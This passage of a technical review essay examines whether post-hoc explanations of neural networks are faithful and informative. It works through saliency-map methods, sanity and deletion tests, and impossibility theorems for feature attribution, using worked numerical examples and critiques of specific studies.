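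Both uses become difficult when nobody can tell a bad model from a bad explanation. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, describe a language network that chose protocols for brain scans. An attribution method highlighted the words that mattered most to its choices. Removing those words made the network perform much worse, which suggested that it did depend on them. But specialists found that the highlights often missed the clinically decisive terms and favoured generic ones. The network may have been using the wrong words, the highlights may have been incomplete, or the removal test may have been too crude to show which. The engineers therefore had to check the attribution method as well as the network.

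### Stop explaining to users

Afroogh and colleagues, who include Ghassemi, combine parts of the other positions. They would stop giving users misleading post-hoc explanations but let developers keep using the same tools for debugging and safety work. Experts in each field would test and certify what the AI produces, and users would rely on them. Afroogh and colleagues compare this to taking acetaminophen on a doctor's advice, even though scientists still do not fully understand how the drug works.

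They argue that an accurate explanation of a large network is too complicated for most users, while a simple one misrepresents the network. They also offer a more formal argument, which they liken to Russell's paradox in set theory. Suppose a simpler model, M2, explains an opaque model, M1. If M2 is complete and faithful, then M1 was never opaque and M2 is unnecessary. If M2 falls short, a further model, M3, must explain how M2 relates to M1. If M3 also falls short, there must be an M4, and so on without end.

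The formal argument is weaker than it looks. Engineers can compare M2 with M1 directly, without an M3, by changing an input and seeing whether both respond alike. An explanation can also be faithful enough for a particular purpose without being complete, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue. The paradox therefore shows that a perfect copy of the model would not be useful as an explanation, but an approximation still can be. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that approximations can improve users' practical understanding of an opaque system, make doctors and AI more accurate together, and help doctors justify their decisions.

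The worry about misleading users does not depend on the paradox. If a simple explanation reassures a doctor about a wrong answer, the hospital might have been better off without the explanation. Afroogh and colleagues argue against having experts check explanations before users see them, because approving an unfaithful explanation only creates "expert-endorsed misinformation". They would have the experts check the AI's answers instead. They admit this could create bottlenecks, introduce the experts' own biases and let powerful interests capture the process. The experts would also have to judge how the system will behave in cases they have not seen, a difficulty certifiers already face.

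### Where they disagree

Five questions divide these authors. The table gives each position's answer in brief.

| Question | Rudin | London | Wood | Vinuesa and colleagues | Afroogh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are post-hoc explanations faithful? | Never completely | Matters less than tested accuracy | Not reliably, and short ones omit a lot | Some are, so engineers must validate them | Not when they are simple enough for users |
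| Can they be informative about complex models? | They summarise trends in the predictions | Medicine often lacks the causal knowledge that a full justification needs | Yes, for tracing faults | Yes, about the mechanisms that matter for a task | Partly, for developers |
| Do they help people? | They can mislead judges and complicate fault-finding | Verified results can matter more | Engineers yes, soldiers in combat much less | Yes, if experts can understand and use them | Developers yes, users often not |
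| What do they cost? | They prolong the use of needless opaque models | Insisting on them may exclude accurate models | False confidence and less training | A false sense of understanding if nobody validates them | Over-reliance and less effort on verification |
| Is there other sufficient evidence? | A model that people can read | Trials of accuracy | Predictable behaviour and a well-trained handler | Performance alone is not enough | Verification by experts |

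## Whether saliency maps show what the network used

Rudin thinks post-hoc explanations can never be completely faithful, while Vinuesa and colleagues think engineers can validate some of them. For image networks, the explanation is usually a saliency map. Each map is the result of a short calculation on the network, so simple arithmetic settles part of this dispute. The rest depends on experiments, whose results often conflict.

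### Input gradients

A network that classifies images computes a score for each class, such as "pedestrian" or "bicycle", and outputs the class with the highest score. An input gradient is the rate at which one of these scores would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. If a network computed a score as three times the first pixel's brightness plus the second's, the gradients would be 3 and 1. In a deep network, software computes the gradient for every pixel in one backward pass through the layers, the same procedure used in training. A saliency map made from these gradients shows large ones as bright pixels.

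Gradients only measure the effect of small changes, which can be misleading. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network with one input, *x*, and this output:

*f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)*

The output rises from 0 to 1 as *x* rises from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. If *x* is 2, a small change to it doesn't affect the output, so the gradient is zero. A map would therefore assign *x* no importance, even though only *x* could have raised the output from 0 to 1. Similarly, if a driving network has already detected a pedestrian with high confidence, its output may hardly change when her pixels brighten slightly, and the map may be dark over her.

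### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the photograph with a baseline, usually a plain black image. Their method, integrated gradients, has four steps:

1. Fade from the baseline to the photograph in small steps.
2. Compute the gradient of every pixel at each step.
3. Average each pixel's gradients over all the steps.
4. Multiply each average by the difference between the pixel's value in the photograph and its value in the baseline.

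In the example with one input, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the input's change of 2 gives *x* a credit of 1, which is the whole rise in the output. The credits always add up to the difference between the photograph's score and the baseline's score.

The total is therefore right, but there may be several reasonable ways to divide it. For a network that outputs the smaller of its two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients give the first input all the credit, while a rival method from the economics of cost sharing gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective". The credit also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is black, any black pixel in the photograph gets no credit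 because it matches the baseline, even if it belongs to the coat of a pedestrian the network has detected.

Integrated gradients also gives identical credits to any two networks that always produce the same outputs. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a requirement for any good attribution method, but it means that if two networks always brake alike for different reasons, the method cannot reveal the difference.

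### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start from a layer deep inside the network instead of from the pixels. Their method is for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers recording how strongly the filter responded at each position. Filters in the last convolutional layer tend to respond to meaningful things such as parts of objects, but their grids are coarse, only 14 by 14 in two of the networks used in the paper.

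To explain the score for one class, Grad-CAM does the following:

1. For every position in every feature map, compute the gradient of the class score with respect to the number there.
2. Average these gradients over all the positions in a feature map. The result is that map's weight.
3. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the maps together.
4. Set negative values to zero and enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph.

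In symbols, if *A* is a feature map with *Z* positions:

*weight of A = (1/Z) × sum of the gradients at all positions in A*

*Grad-CAM map = max(0, sum over all feature maps of weight × feature map)*

The averaging in the second step can discard information about where the evidence was. For example, a small network might have two feature maps, each 2 by 2. Map A is (4, 0; 0, 0), where the semicolon separates the top row from the bottom row, and all its gradients are 0.5. Map B is (0, 3; 3, 0), with gradients (0, 1; −1, 0). A's weight is 0.5. B's weight is the mean of 0, 1, −1 and 0, which is zero, so B contributes nothing to the saliency map.

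If the class score is simply the sum of each number times its gradient, the real contributions are easy to work out:

| Position | Contribution of map A | Contribution of map B | Value in the Grad-CAM map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | +2 | 0 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 | +3 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Grad-CAM map has one bright cell, at the top left. The top right cell raised the score more but is completely dark, and the map doesn't show that the bottom left cell lowered the score by just as much.

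Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this problem and proposed HiResCAM to fix it. HiResCAM multiplies each number by its own gradient before adding the maps, which in the example gives 2, 3, −3 and 0. Some networks have just one fully connected layer after their feature maps, and that layer gives every number its own weight for each class. Draelos and Carin prove that in these networks the products add up to the class score, apart from a constant, so the map shows what each position contributed to the score.

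Grad-CAM is as reliable as HiResCAM for many common networks, including the ResNet and DenseNet families, because they average each feature map before the last layer. Every position in a feature map then has the same gradient, so averaging the gradients loses nothing and the two methods produce the same picture. For networks with several layers after the feature maps, Draelos and Carin offer no guarantee for either method. A certifier therefore has to know which layers follow the feature maps before deciding how much to trust a Grad-CAM map. Even a guaranteed map only locates evidence on the coarse grid, and each cell depends on a patch of the photograph much larger than the cell itself.

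### Scrambling the network

When there is no proof, an experiment can at least identify maps that have little to do with the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two such tests.

In the first test, Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's weights, starting with the layer nearest the output and working down until nothing the network had learned remained. At each stage they drew a new map of the same image and compared it with the original map. A map that depends on what the network learned should change a great deal. They ran this test on Inception v3, a network trained to classify photographs from the ImageNet collection, and on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

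In the second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the digits and clothes, so that a picture of a 0 might have the label 7, and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only guess the labels of new pictures. Its maps should therefore differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided Backpropagation is a version of the input gradient that discards negative values as it passes back through the layers, which makes the picture cleaner. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that picture by the Grad-CAM map to get finer detail. In the first test, the maps from both methods stayed the same however many layers Adebayo and colleagues scrambled. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces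 outlines in an image without using a trained network.

With integrated gradients, a bird was still recognisable in the map after several stages of scrambling, although the pattern of positive and negative credits no longer matched the original. The method multiplies the gradients by the pixel values, so the photograph stays visible even when the gradients are random. Somebody judging by eye could easily mistake such a map for a real explanation.

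People often misreport these results. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives Grad-CAM as its example of a gradient-based method, then says sanity checks show that the maps from such methods are only weakly tied to what the network learned, like the output of edge detectors. Guided Grad-CAM failed the checks in this way, but Grad-CAM passed them. The similar names probably contribute to the confusion. Grad-CAM's pass does have a small exception, since on Inception v3 one similarity measure grouped its maps with those of the two methods that failed.

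A map must pass this test to help someone debug a network, since a map that stays the same when the network changes cannot reveal what is wrong with the network. But a map can pass without explaining anything. A program that used the network's weights to seed a random pattern would pass easily, because new weights would give a new pattern. Grad-CAM passed even though its averaging can hide the strongest evidence for a class, as the 2 by 2 example shows.

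### Does the result depend on the task?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that failing a sanity check is not conclusive either. If a picture contains only a handwritten digit, a good map of a trained network should highlight the digit, but so might a good map of an untrained network, because there is nothing else to respond to. The two maps could then look alike even if the method were perfectly sensitive to the network. Photographs with one large object in the middle may have the same problem.

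They therefore designed tasks where the correct map was known and a random network would not be expected to produce it. In one, they put two small photographs side by side, such as one of an espresso and one of a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object that belonged to the first of two groups. The trained network's maps highlighted the espresso but not the baboon, while a random network's maps highlighted both. This held for plain gradients and for Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the original tests.

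Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the original failure may be due more to the task than to the method. Their evidence is mostly example maps, and they compared only these two methods. Even if they are right, the failure still matters to someone using Guided Backpropagation on ordinary photographs. If the map looks the same for a trained network and a random one, that person learns nothing about the training from it.

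The test results also depend on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) extended the tests to networks that draw a box around each object and label it, as a car's software might do with pedestrians. They tried Guided Backpropagation, integrated gradients and a smoothed version of each on three detectors, and scored by eye how much the maps changed after randomisation. All four methods scored 7 on the newest detector, EfficientDet-D0. On the older Faster R-CNN, both forms of Guided Backpropagation scored only 1, because the randomised network left a checkerboard pattern in the maps.

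Guided Backpropagation did well on EfficientDet-D0 because its result there was the plain gradient. The method modifies the gradient only at one type of unit, and that detector has none.

The study is less clear about which detectors pass. Padmanabhan and colleagues report in their results that every method passed the weight test, but they conclude that SSD, the third detector, was insensitive to the scrambling. They also conclude that EfficientDet-D0 passed the label test, although they describe running that test only on SSD. They used just 15 images for the weight test. Still, the checkerboards are a good reason to repeat the tests for each combination of network and method instead of relying on a method's reputation.

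### Removing the highlighted pixels

A deletion test is a more systematic version of blanking out a pedestrian's pixels. The tester removes parts of the image in order, starting with those the map marks as most important, and records how quickly the network's confidence falls. In an insertion test, the tester starts with an empty image and restores the parts in the same order. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly in the first test and rise quickly in the second.

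Selvaraju and colleagues did something similar when they introduced Grad-CAM. In 2,510 images, they covered one patch at a time and compared the effect on the network's score with the map. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Both figures were higher than those for the other methods they tried, but still low. Guided Grad-CAM, which did slightly better here, later failed the randomisation tests.

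The result can also depend on how the tester removes a patch. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen studied this in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), using a network that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They had 1,022 scans, each of one breast, and kept 116 for testing. The network was a transformer, which divides an image into patches and calculates how much each patch should influence the others.

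They tested seven kinds of saliency map by deleting patches in steps of 5%. The score is the average confidence throughout the deletion, so a lower score means a more faithful map. They removed patches in four ways: painting them black, painting them white, filling them with the darkest value in the scan, or "attention masking", which leaves them out of the transformer's calculations. The table gives scores for three of the saliency methods and for deleting patches in random order. Gradient Attention Rollout was made for transformers.

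| Order of deletion | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM is hardly better than chance and HiResCAM is slightly worse, but both are clearly better than chance with attention masking. Poolpol and colleagues think the painted patches disturb the network wherever they appear because they are so unlike anything in a real scan. They regard attention masking as the most principled of the four.

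They also correctly report that the ranking of the methods changes with how patches are removed, but the margins of error of the top two overlap. The removal method has a larger effect on the gap between the maps and chance. A tester who used only black patches might reject Grad-CAM as almost useless for this network, while one who used attention masking might approve it.

The insertion test also favoured Grad-CAM, which scored 0.637 compared with 0.505 for a random order (higher is better). But Gradient Attention Rollout did slightly better over the first 30% of deletions, which affect the parts a doctor would notice most. HiResCAM did worse than both, but its mathematical guarantee does not cover transformers. These results come from a single network that classified only 57% of the test scans correctly. The ranking might be different for a better network, although a map should be faithful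 to a poor one too.

### Retraining on damaged images

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant value. The accuracy of a network trained on normal photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was still in the damaged photographs, and the first network had failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

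Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The tester removes the pixels that a map ranks highest from every training and test image, trains a new network from scratch, and measures how much accuracy drops. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better on this test than a random choice of pixels. Two methods that combine many noisy copies of a map did much better. They did not test Grad-CAM, so their result is not evidence against it.

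Retraining solves one problem, but the tester is then measuring a different network. Suppose the original network recognises pedestrians by their legs, and a faithful map highlights them. If the tester removes the legs from every image and retrains, the new network can learn to recognise pedestrians by their heads and may be just as accurate. The map would then get a poor score even though it was right about the original network. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of network and the duplicate information in images. They suggest removing pixels in stages and watching for a sudden drop in accuracy when the last of the duplicate information is removed.

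ROAR also seems to reward blurry maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied ROAR to small photographs and found that Grad-CAM did well. With integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were removed. The study's own method did slightly worse than Grad-CAM, but blurring its maps closed the gap. Blurring adds no information about the network. It probably helps because a smooth map removes whole regions, while a speckled one leaves neighbouring pixels that a new network can use to fill in the gaps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias towards blurriness in ROAR and a related test, ROAD.

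These tests can give conflicting results even when each is done correctly. Suppose a driving network brakes if it detects either a woman or her bicycle. If testers delete the woman from the image, the car still brakes because of the bicycle, so she appears not to matter. If they insert only the woman into an empty scene, the car also brakes, so she appears to matter a great deal. Both results are correct, because deletion measures whether a part of the image is necessary and insertion measures whether it is enough. Retraining measures whether the rest of the image contains the same information. A manufacturer that reports a single "faithfulness score" should therefore say which test produced it and how the testers removed the pixels.

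### Comparing maps with a doctor's markings

One possible way to avoid these difficulties is to compare saliency maps with an expert's markings of the right part of the image. In 2022, Saporta and colleagues compared seven saliency methods, including Grad-CAM, with outlines that radiologists had drawn around signs of disease on chest X-rays. Grad-CAM generally located the disease better than the other methods, but all seven did significantly worse than a human benchmark. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on abnormalities that were small or had complicated shapes.

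This is a useful warning to any hospital that wants to use the maps to locate disease. It does not show whether the maps are faithful, because the radiologists marked where the disease was, and nobody knows whether the network used that part of the image. Agreement with their markings measures plausibility. In Rudin's example, a network relied on the word "portable" in X-rays. A faithful map would highlight that word and agree poorly with a radiologist's marking, while a program that always highlighted the lungs would agree better and reveal nothing about the network.

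Draelos and Carin make this argument in general terms and also illustrate it. They trained two networks of the type for which HiResCAM is provably exact, and compared HiResCAM and Grad-CAM maps with human outlines of everyday objects. On average, Grad-CAM overlapped slightly more with the outlines (31.8% against 29.1% for one network, and 29.4% against 28.9% for the other). They also showed 250 pairs of maps to online workers. For most types of object, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be the one focused on the object, even though it was less faithful to the network. For sofas, they chose Grad-CAM 80% of the time and HiResCAM 13%.

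Human markings become more useful once a saliency method is known to be faithful to a particular network. Poor agreement between the map and the markings then suggests a fault in the network, which is relying on the background. Without that knowledge, the fault could be in the network or the map. Good agreement is not entirely reliable either, because someone can deliberately alter a map without changing the network's predictions.

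### What a map can still do

A saliency map can give an engineer an idea to test even if its faithfulness is doubtful. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. It did well on other pictures from the search engine but was only 82% accurate on a separate test set. Grad-CAM maps suggested that it was relying on faces and hairstyles. The evidence came from two further steps. First, they counted the people in the training pictures and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Then they retrained the network on the same number of pictures, with more female doctors and male nurses, and it reached 90% on a more balanced test set.

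Saliency maps can also help flag individual mistakes. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust Deep Neural Networks?*, studied networks that inspect pictures of electrical parts for surface defects. The dangerous error is a missed defect, so they looked for warning signs in the pictures that a network had passed as good.

The method compares saliency maps from Grad-CAM and FullGrad. Grad-CAM produces one map for the answer "defect" and a different one for "no defect". FullGrad produces nearly the same map for both answers and tends to highlight anything that stands out from the background. If the FullGrad map overlaps much more with the "defect" map than with the "no defect" map, the part may have a defect even though the network answered "no defect". The method flags the picture when the first overlap exceeds the second by more than 0.2, with each measured on a scale from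 0 to 1.

On the larger of two public collections, the network passed 906 test pictures, of which 19 contained defects. The method flagged 10 of the 19, along with 64 pictures of good parts. About one in seven flagged pictures contained a defect the network had missed, compared with about one in 48 of all the pictures it had passed. An inspector with limited time would find many more defects by checking the flagged pictures than by checking passed pictures at random.

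Dong and colleagues also tried a simpler method, flagging pictures on which the network was less than 95% confident. This found only 2 of the 19 missed defects, and they conclude that confidence is a poor guide. But it raised only 13 false alarms, so the proportion of real misses among its flags was almost the same as with the maps. They did not report results for a higher threshold, which would have flagged more pictures and might have caught more defects. The advantage of using maps is therefore less certain than it looks.

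To catch more of the defective parts that the network had missed, the researchers altered each picture slightly to raise the network's score for "defect" before drawing the maps. This caught 17 of the 19 missed parts but also flagged 468 good ones. With a second network, the method caught all 14 missed parts but also flagged 631 of the 881 good parts that the network had passed. A factory might accept that many false alarms for aircraft components, but it would be checking most of its output by hand.

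This use of maps requires only that the difference between the two maps be larger when the network has missed a defect, so neither map has to be faithful. A factory can check this by counting how often it holds. Dong and colleagues did their count with benchmark pictures, so a factory would have to repeat it with its own parts, and again whenever it retrained the network.

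## Whether explaining one decision tells us about a complex model

HiResCAM maps are provably exact for some networks, but each map describes a single photograph. A certifier also has to judge cases that nobody has explained. Researchers have worked out how much one explanation can reveal about such cases, mostly for models whose input is a row of a table, such as an applicant's income and debts.

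### LIME, SHAP, counterfactuals and anchors

LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an input, runs the model on each, and fits the linear formula that best matches the outputs. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. A coefficient of 0.2 for income means that, for inputs close to the original, the model's score rises by about 0.2 for each additional unit of income.

SHAP shares out the model's output among the features using Shapley values, which come from game theory. For any subset *S* of the features, let *v(S)* be the model's average output when the features in *S* keep the applicant's values and the others take values from the data. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in *v* from adding that feature, taken over every subset that lacks it. With *n* features, a subset of size *s* has this weight in the average:

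*s! × (n − s − 1)! / n!*

Suppose a lending model uses only two facts about an applicant and gives these scores, and all four kinds of applicant are equally common:

| | Has a mortgage | No mortgage |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Low income | 0.0 | 0.6 |

The average score is 0.5. An applicant with a high income and a mortgage scores 0.8. Fixing only the high income gives an average of 0.7, and fixing only the mortgage gives 0.4. Income therefore adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes after the mortgage, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is 0.3. The mortgage subtracts 0.1 if it comes first and adds 0.1 if it comes second, so its value is zero. The two values add up to 0.3, the difference between 0.8 and the average score. But without the mortgage the applicant would have scored 0.6, so a value of zero does not mean that the mortgage made no difference.

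Computing exact Shapley values requires evaluating *v* for every subset of the features. Twenty features have about a million subsets, and each further feature doubles the number. Software therefore usually estimates Shapley values from a sample of subsets.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision, such as "you would have got the loan if you had earned £3,000 more". Günther, Szabados and colleagues distinguish two versions in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025). A strong counterfactual is the nearest input with a different decision, so every closer input gets the original decision. A weak counterfactual is any input with a different decision. Practical programs search for a nearby counterfactual without proving that it is the nearest, so they produce weak ones.

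An anchor is a rule that the applicant satisfies, such as "income above £40,000 and no missed payments". It comes with a precision, which is the share of cases satisfying the rule that get the same decision as the applicant.

### What counts as informative

Günther and colleagues begin with the set of all functions the model could be, given what is already known about it. Learning the model's output for one input rules out every function that gives a different output there, and learning the explanation also rules out every function that would have had a different explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining functions form a set that is less complex than before, not just smaller.

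They measure the complexity of a set of functions by its Rademacher complexity, which captures how well the set can fit random noise:

1. Draw some inputs at random.
2. Toss a coin for each input and label it +1 or −1.
3. Find the function in the set that fits these labels best, by multiplying each output by its label and averaging the results.
4. Repeat with new inputs and coin tosses, and average the best scores.

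If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a set of functions that can fit any labels scores 1. A set with only one function scores 0, because its matches and mismatches cancel out on average. If the score is high, knowing that the model belongs to the set tells us very little about what it will do on other inputs.

For example, suppose a certifier knows that a model's graph is a straight line. One output gives the certifier a point on the line but not its slope. The gradient gives the slope, and the point and slope together determine the whole line.

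An explanation can be perfectly faithful and still fail this test. "The car braked because its braking score was 0.6" is faithful but gives no information beyond the output. The gradient of a small decision tree also fails. A tree's output changes only in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Learning that the gradient is zero at the explained input rules out only the trees that have a step exactly there, and the remaining trees are just as complex as before.

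### Two braking scores with the same explanation

Suppose a car brakes when its braking score is at least 0.5, and let *d* be the distance from the explained input as one feature changes. Here are two possible scores:

*f(d) = 0.6 + 0.2d*

*g(d) = f(d) − 50d²*

At *d* = 0, *f* and *g* both have a score of 0.6 and a gradient of 0.2, so a gradient explanation is the same for both. At *d* = 0.1, the car brakes under *f* (0.62) but not under *g* (0.12).

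The explanation becomes useful if the certifier also knows that the score's curvature, the rate at which its gradient changes, never exceeds 1. The score can then differ from the straight line by at most half of *d*², which is 0.005 at *d* = 0.1. The score there must lie between 0.615 and 0.625, so the car brakes. The bound rules out *g*, which has a curvature of 100. It also guarantees braking for every *d* from about −0.29 to 0.69. If the certifier could only show that the curvature was at most 100, braking would be guaranteed only from about −0.04 to 0.05.

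A gradient explanation can be uninformative even when the gradient is limited. If the score never changes by more than 1 per unit of *d*, the score of 0.6 already guarantees braking at every input within 0.1 of the explained one. Knowing that the gradient is 0.2 at the explained input doesn't extend that range, because the gradient could change immediately.

Günther and colleagues prove general results of this kind:

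| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | a function with limited gradient and curvature |
| Weak counterfactual | any continuous function, or a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| SHAP | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
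| Anchor without exceptions | – | a tree of any depth |
| Strong counterfactual | – | any continuous function, or a tree of any depth |

The proof for gradients uses the same trick as *g*. It starts with any function that fits the random labels and changes it in a tiny region around the explained input, so that its value and gradient at that input are right. The randomly drawn inputs almost certainly lie outside that region, so the function fits their labels as well as before.

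The result for SHAP is more surprising, since SHAP takes account of the model's behaviour far from the explained input, though only through the model's overall average and its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the explained one. A deep enough tree can fit random labels in regions so small that they contain no such inputs. SHAP fails even for models that add up a separate deep tree for each feature, although it exactly recovers each feature's contribution to the output.

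Strong counterfactuals and anchors without exceptions succeed because they describe a whole region in which the decision stays the same. A gradient explanation can do something similar if the developer guarantees a limit on how fast the gradient changes within a stated distance. Günther and colleagues think current methods reveal nothing tangible without such a guarantee or an assurance that the model is simple, and they doubt that these methods could satisfy Article 86 of the AI Act.

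That conclusion is too strong for some purposes. A rejected applicant may only want to know what would have got them the loan, and a weak counterfactual answers this correctly. It counts as uninformative because it reveals the model's decision on just one more input. But an ordinary test result also reveals only one decision, so by the same measure even a million test results would be uninformative about an arbitrary continuous function. Testers avoid this problem by drawing cases at random from the conditions of use, which lets them estimate the average error rate without assuming anything about the model's shape.

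The measure also doesn't show how much an informative explanation reveals. Limiting a tree to a thousand levels, for example, might reduce its complexity by far too little to matter. Günther and colleagues leave measuring the amount of information to future work. They developed their theory for tabular data and did not study what it implies for images, although the mathematics covers those too.

### When attributions are no better than guessing

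In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask the more practical question of whether someone can tell from a feature attribution what the model would do if one feature changed a little. An applicant might want to know whether a higher income would raise their score, or a hospital whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis.

The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the model's average output on some baseline data. It is linear if, for a model that adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

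The theorem also needs two assumptions. One is that the feature can vary continuously around its current value, and that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about. The other is that the model could behave in either of the ways the user wants to tell apart within that range, and could follow any two-piece linear function outside it. Moderately large ReLU networks meet this condition. (A ReLU is a unit that passes on positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.)

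Under these assumptions, any test that relies only on the attribution satisfies:

*specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity*

In the watermark example, sensitivity is the probability of detecting that a model relies on the watermark, and specificity is the probability of correctly finding that a model does not. Both are worst-case values over all the models in question. A test guaranteed to detect 90% of the models that rely on the watermark cannot be guaranteed to clear more than 10% of those that don't. Ignoring the attribution and guessing at random that a model relies on the watermark 90% of the time would do just as well.

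Suppose two models, each with a single feature, both output 0.6 for the explained input and 0.2 for the baseline. For both models, any complete attribution method must give the feature a score of 0.4, the difference between those outputs. But if the feature increases slightly, one model's output may rise while the other's falls. The score depends on the model's output at a distant baseline, which need not be related to its behaviour near the explained input.

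Plain gradients do better for very small changes, because they measure exactly how the output responds to them. But it is hard to know how small the change has to be. In the braking example, the gradient correctly shows that *g* is rising at the explained input, but *g* starts to fall once *d* passes 0.002.

### Two arguments that prove less

*The Attribution Impossibility*, a 2026 preprint by three independent researchers (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads), needs more caution. It concerns models trained on the same data with different random seeds. If income and debt are strongly correlated, one model may rely more on income and another more on debt. No single ranking of the two by importance can then be correct for both models.

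Caraker and colleagues' proof is sound but follows almost immediately from the definitions, and it does not limit what we can learn about a single fixed model. The 305 machine-checked theorems and lemmas show that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but those assumptions may not hold for a given network. Caraker and colleagues also claim that Bilodeau and colleagues proved completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP has both. They usefully warn that a bank may give different reasons for the same kind of refusal after retraining its model. They report unstable attributions in 68% of 77 public datasets.

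Caraker and colleagues also cite Rao (2025) for limits on explanation based on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes something. In the simplest argument of this kind, an explanation shorter than the shortest program for a model must disagree with the model on some input, because otherwise the explanation would be a shorter program for the model. This makes Rudin's point about imperfect explanations precise, but it does not show how often the explanation and the model disagree, which might be on only one image in a billion. A network may also compute something much simpler than its size suggests, and there is no general method for calculating Kolmogorov complexity.

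### Do trained networks behave this badly?

All these proofs allow for models that people may never build. Training does not pick a function at random, and a real braking network might never contain anything like the sudden drop in *g*.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the problem appears in practice. They used five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three collections of small images. For each dataset they trained ten networks and computed attributions for 20 test examples. They then changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. This gave them the right answers to two questions: whether raising the feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it.

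SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

The tabular results are good evidence that the problem extends beyond contrived models. The image results are harder to interpret, because Bilodeau and colleagues treated each pixel as a separate feature and checked only ten pixels per hypothesis test. People usually look at whole regions of a saliency map, such as the area covering a pedestrian, and a map could be useful for regions even if it is unreliable about single pixels.

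Evidence also suggests that ordinary image networks are not smooth enough for the positive results to apply. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, note that ReLU networks have sharp transitions and sometimes rely on individual pixels. No curvature bound can hold across a point where a ReLU network's gradient jumps. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained otherwise identical networks with smoothed versions of the ReLU and got smoother gradients. They also warn that smoothing only the explanation makes it less faithful, because it then describes a smoother substitute for the network.

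A developer can therefore make a network easier to explain while training it. Günther and colleagues cite work showing that image classifiers with low curvature can still be highly accurate. But someone still has to establish the bound for the finished network.

A tester can also skip the attribution and test the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues show that if a model's output cannot change too quickly, a tester can find out whether a feature matters by trying enough altered inputs. Suppose the output can change by at most 1 per unit of the feature, and the tester wants to know whether changing the feature by up to 0.05 can move the output by 0.01. By their formula, five random trials would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. For ten features changing together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, they estimate about 20,000 trials. The number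 of trials grows exponentially with the number of features, and at that rate 20 features would need about 200 million.

### Explanations with proofs

Some researchers have responded to these problems with explanations backed by a proof about a whole region of inputs. They use a verifier, a program that takes a network and a range of permitted changes to an input. The verifier either proves that none of the changes alters the network's answer, finds one that does, or runs out of time.

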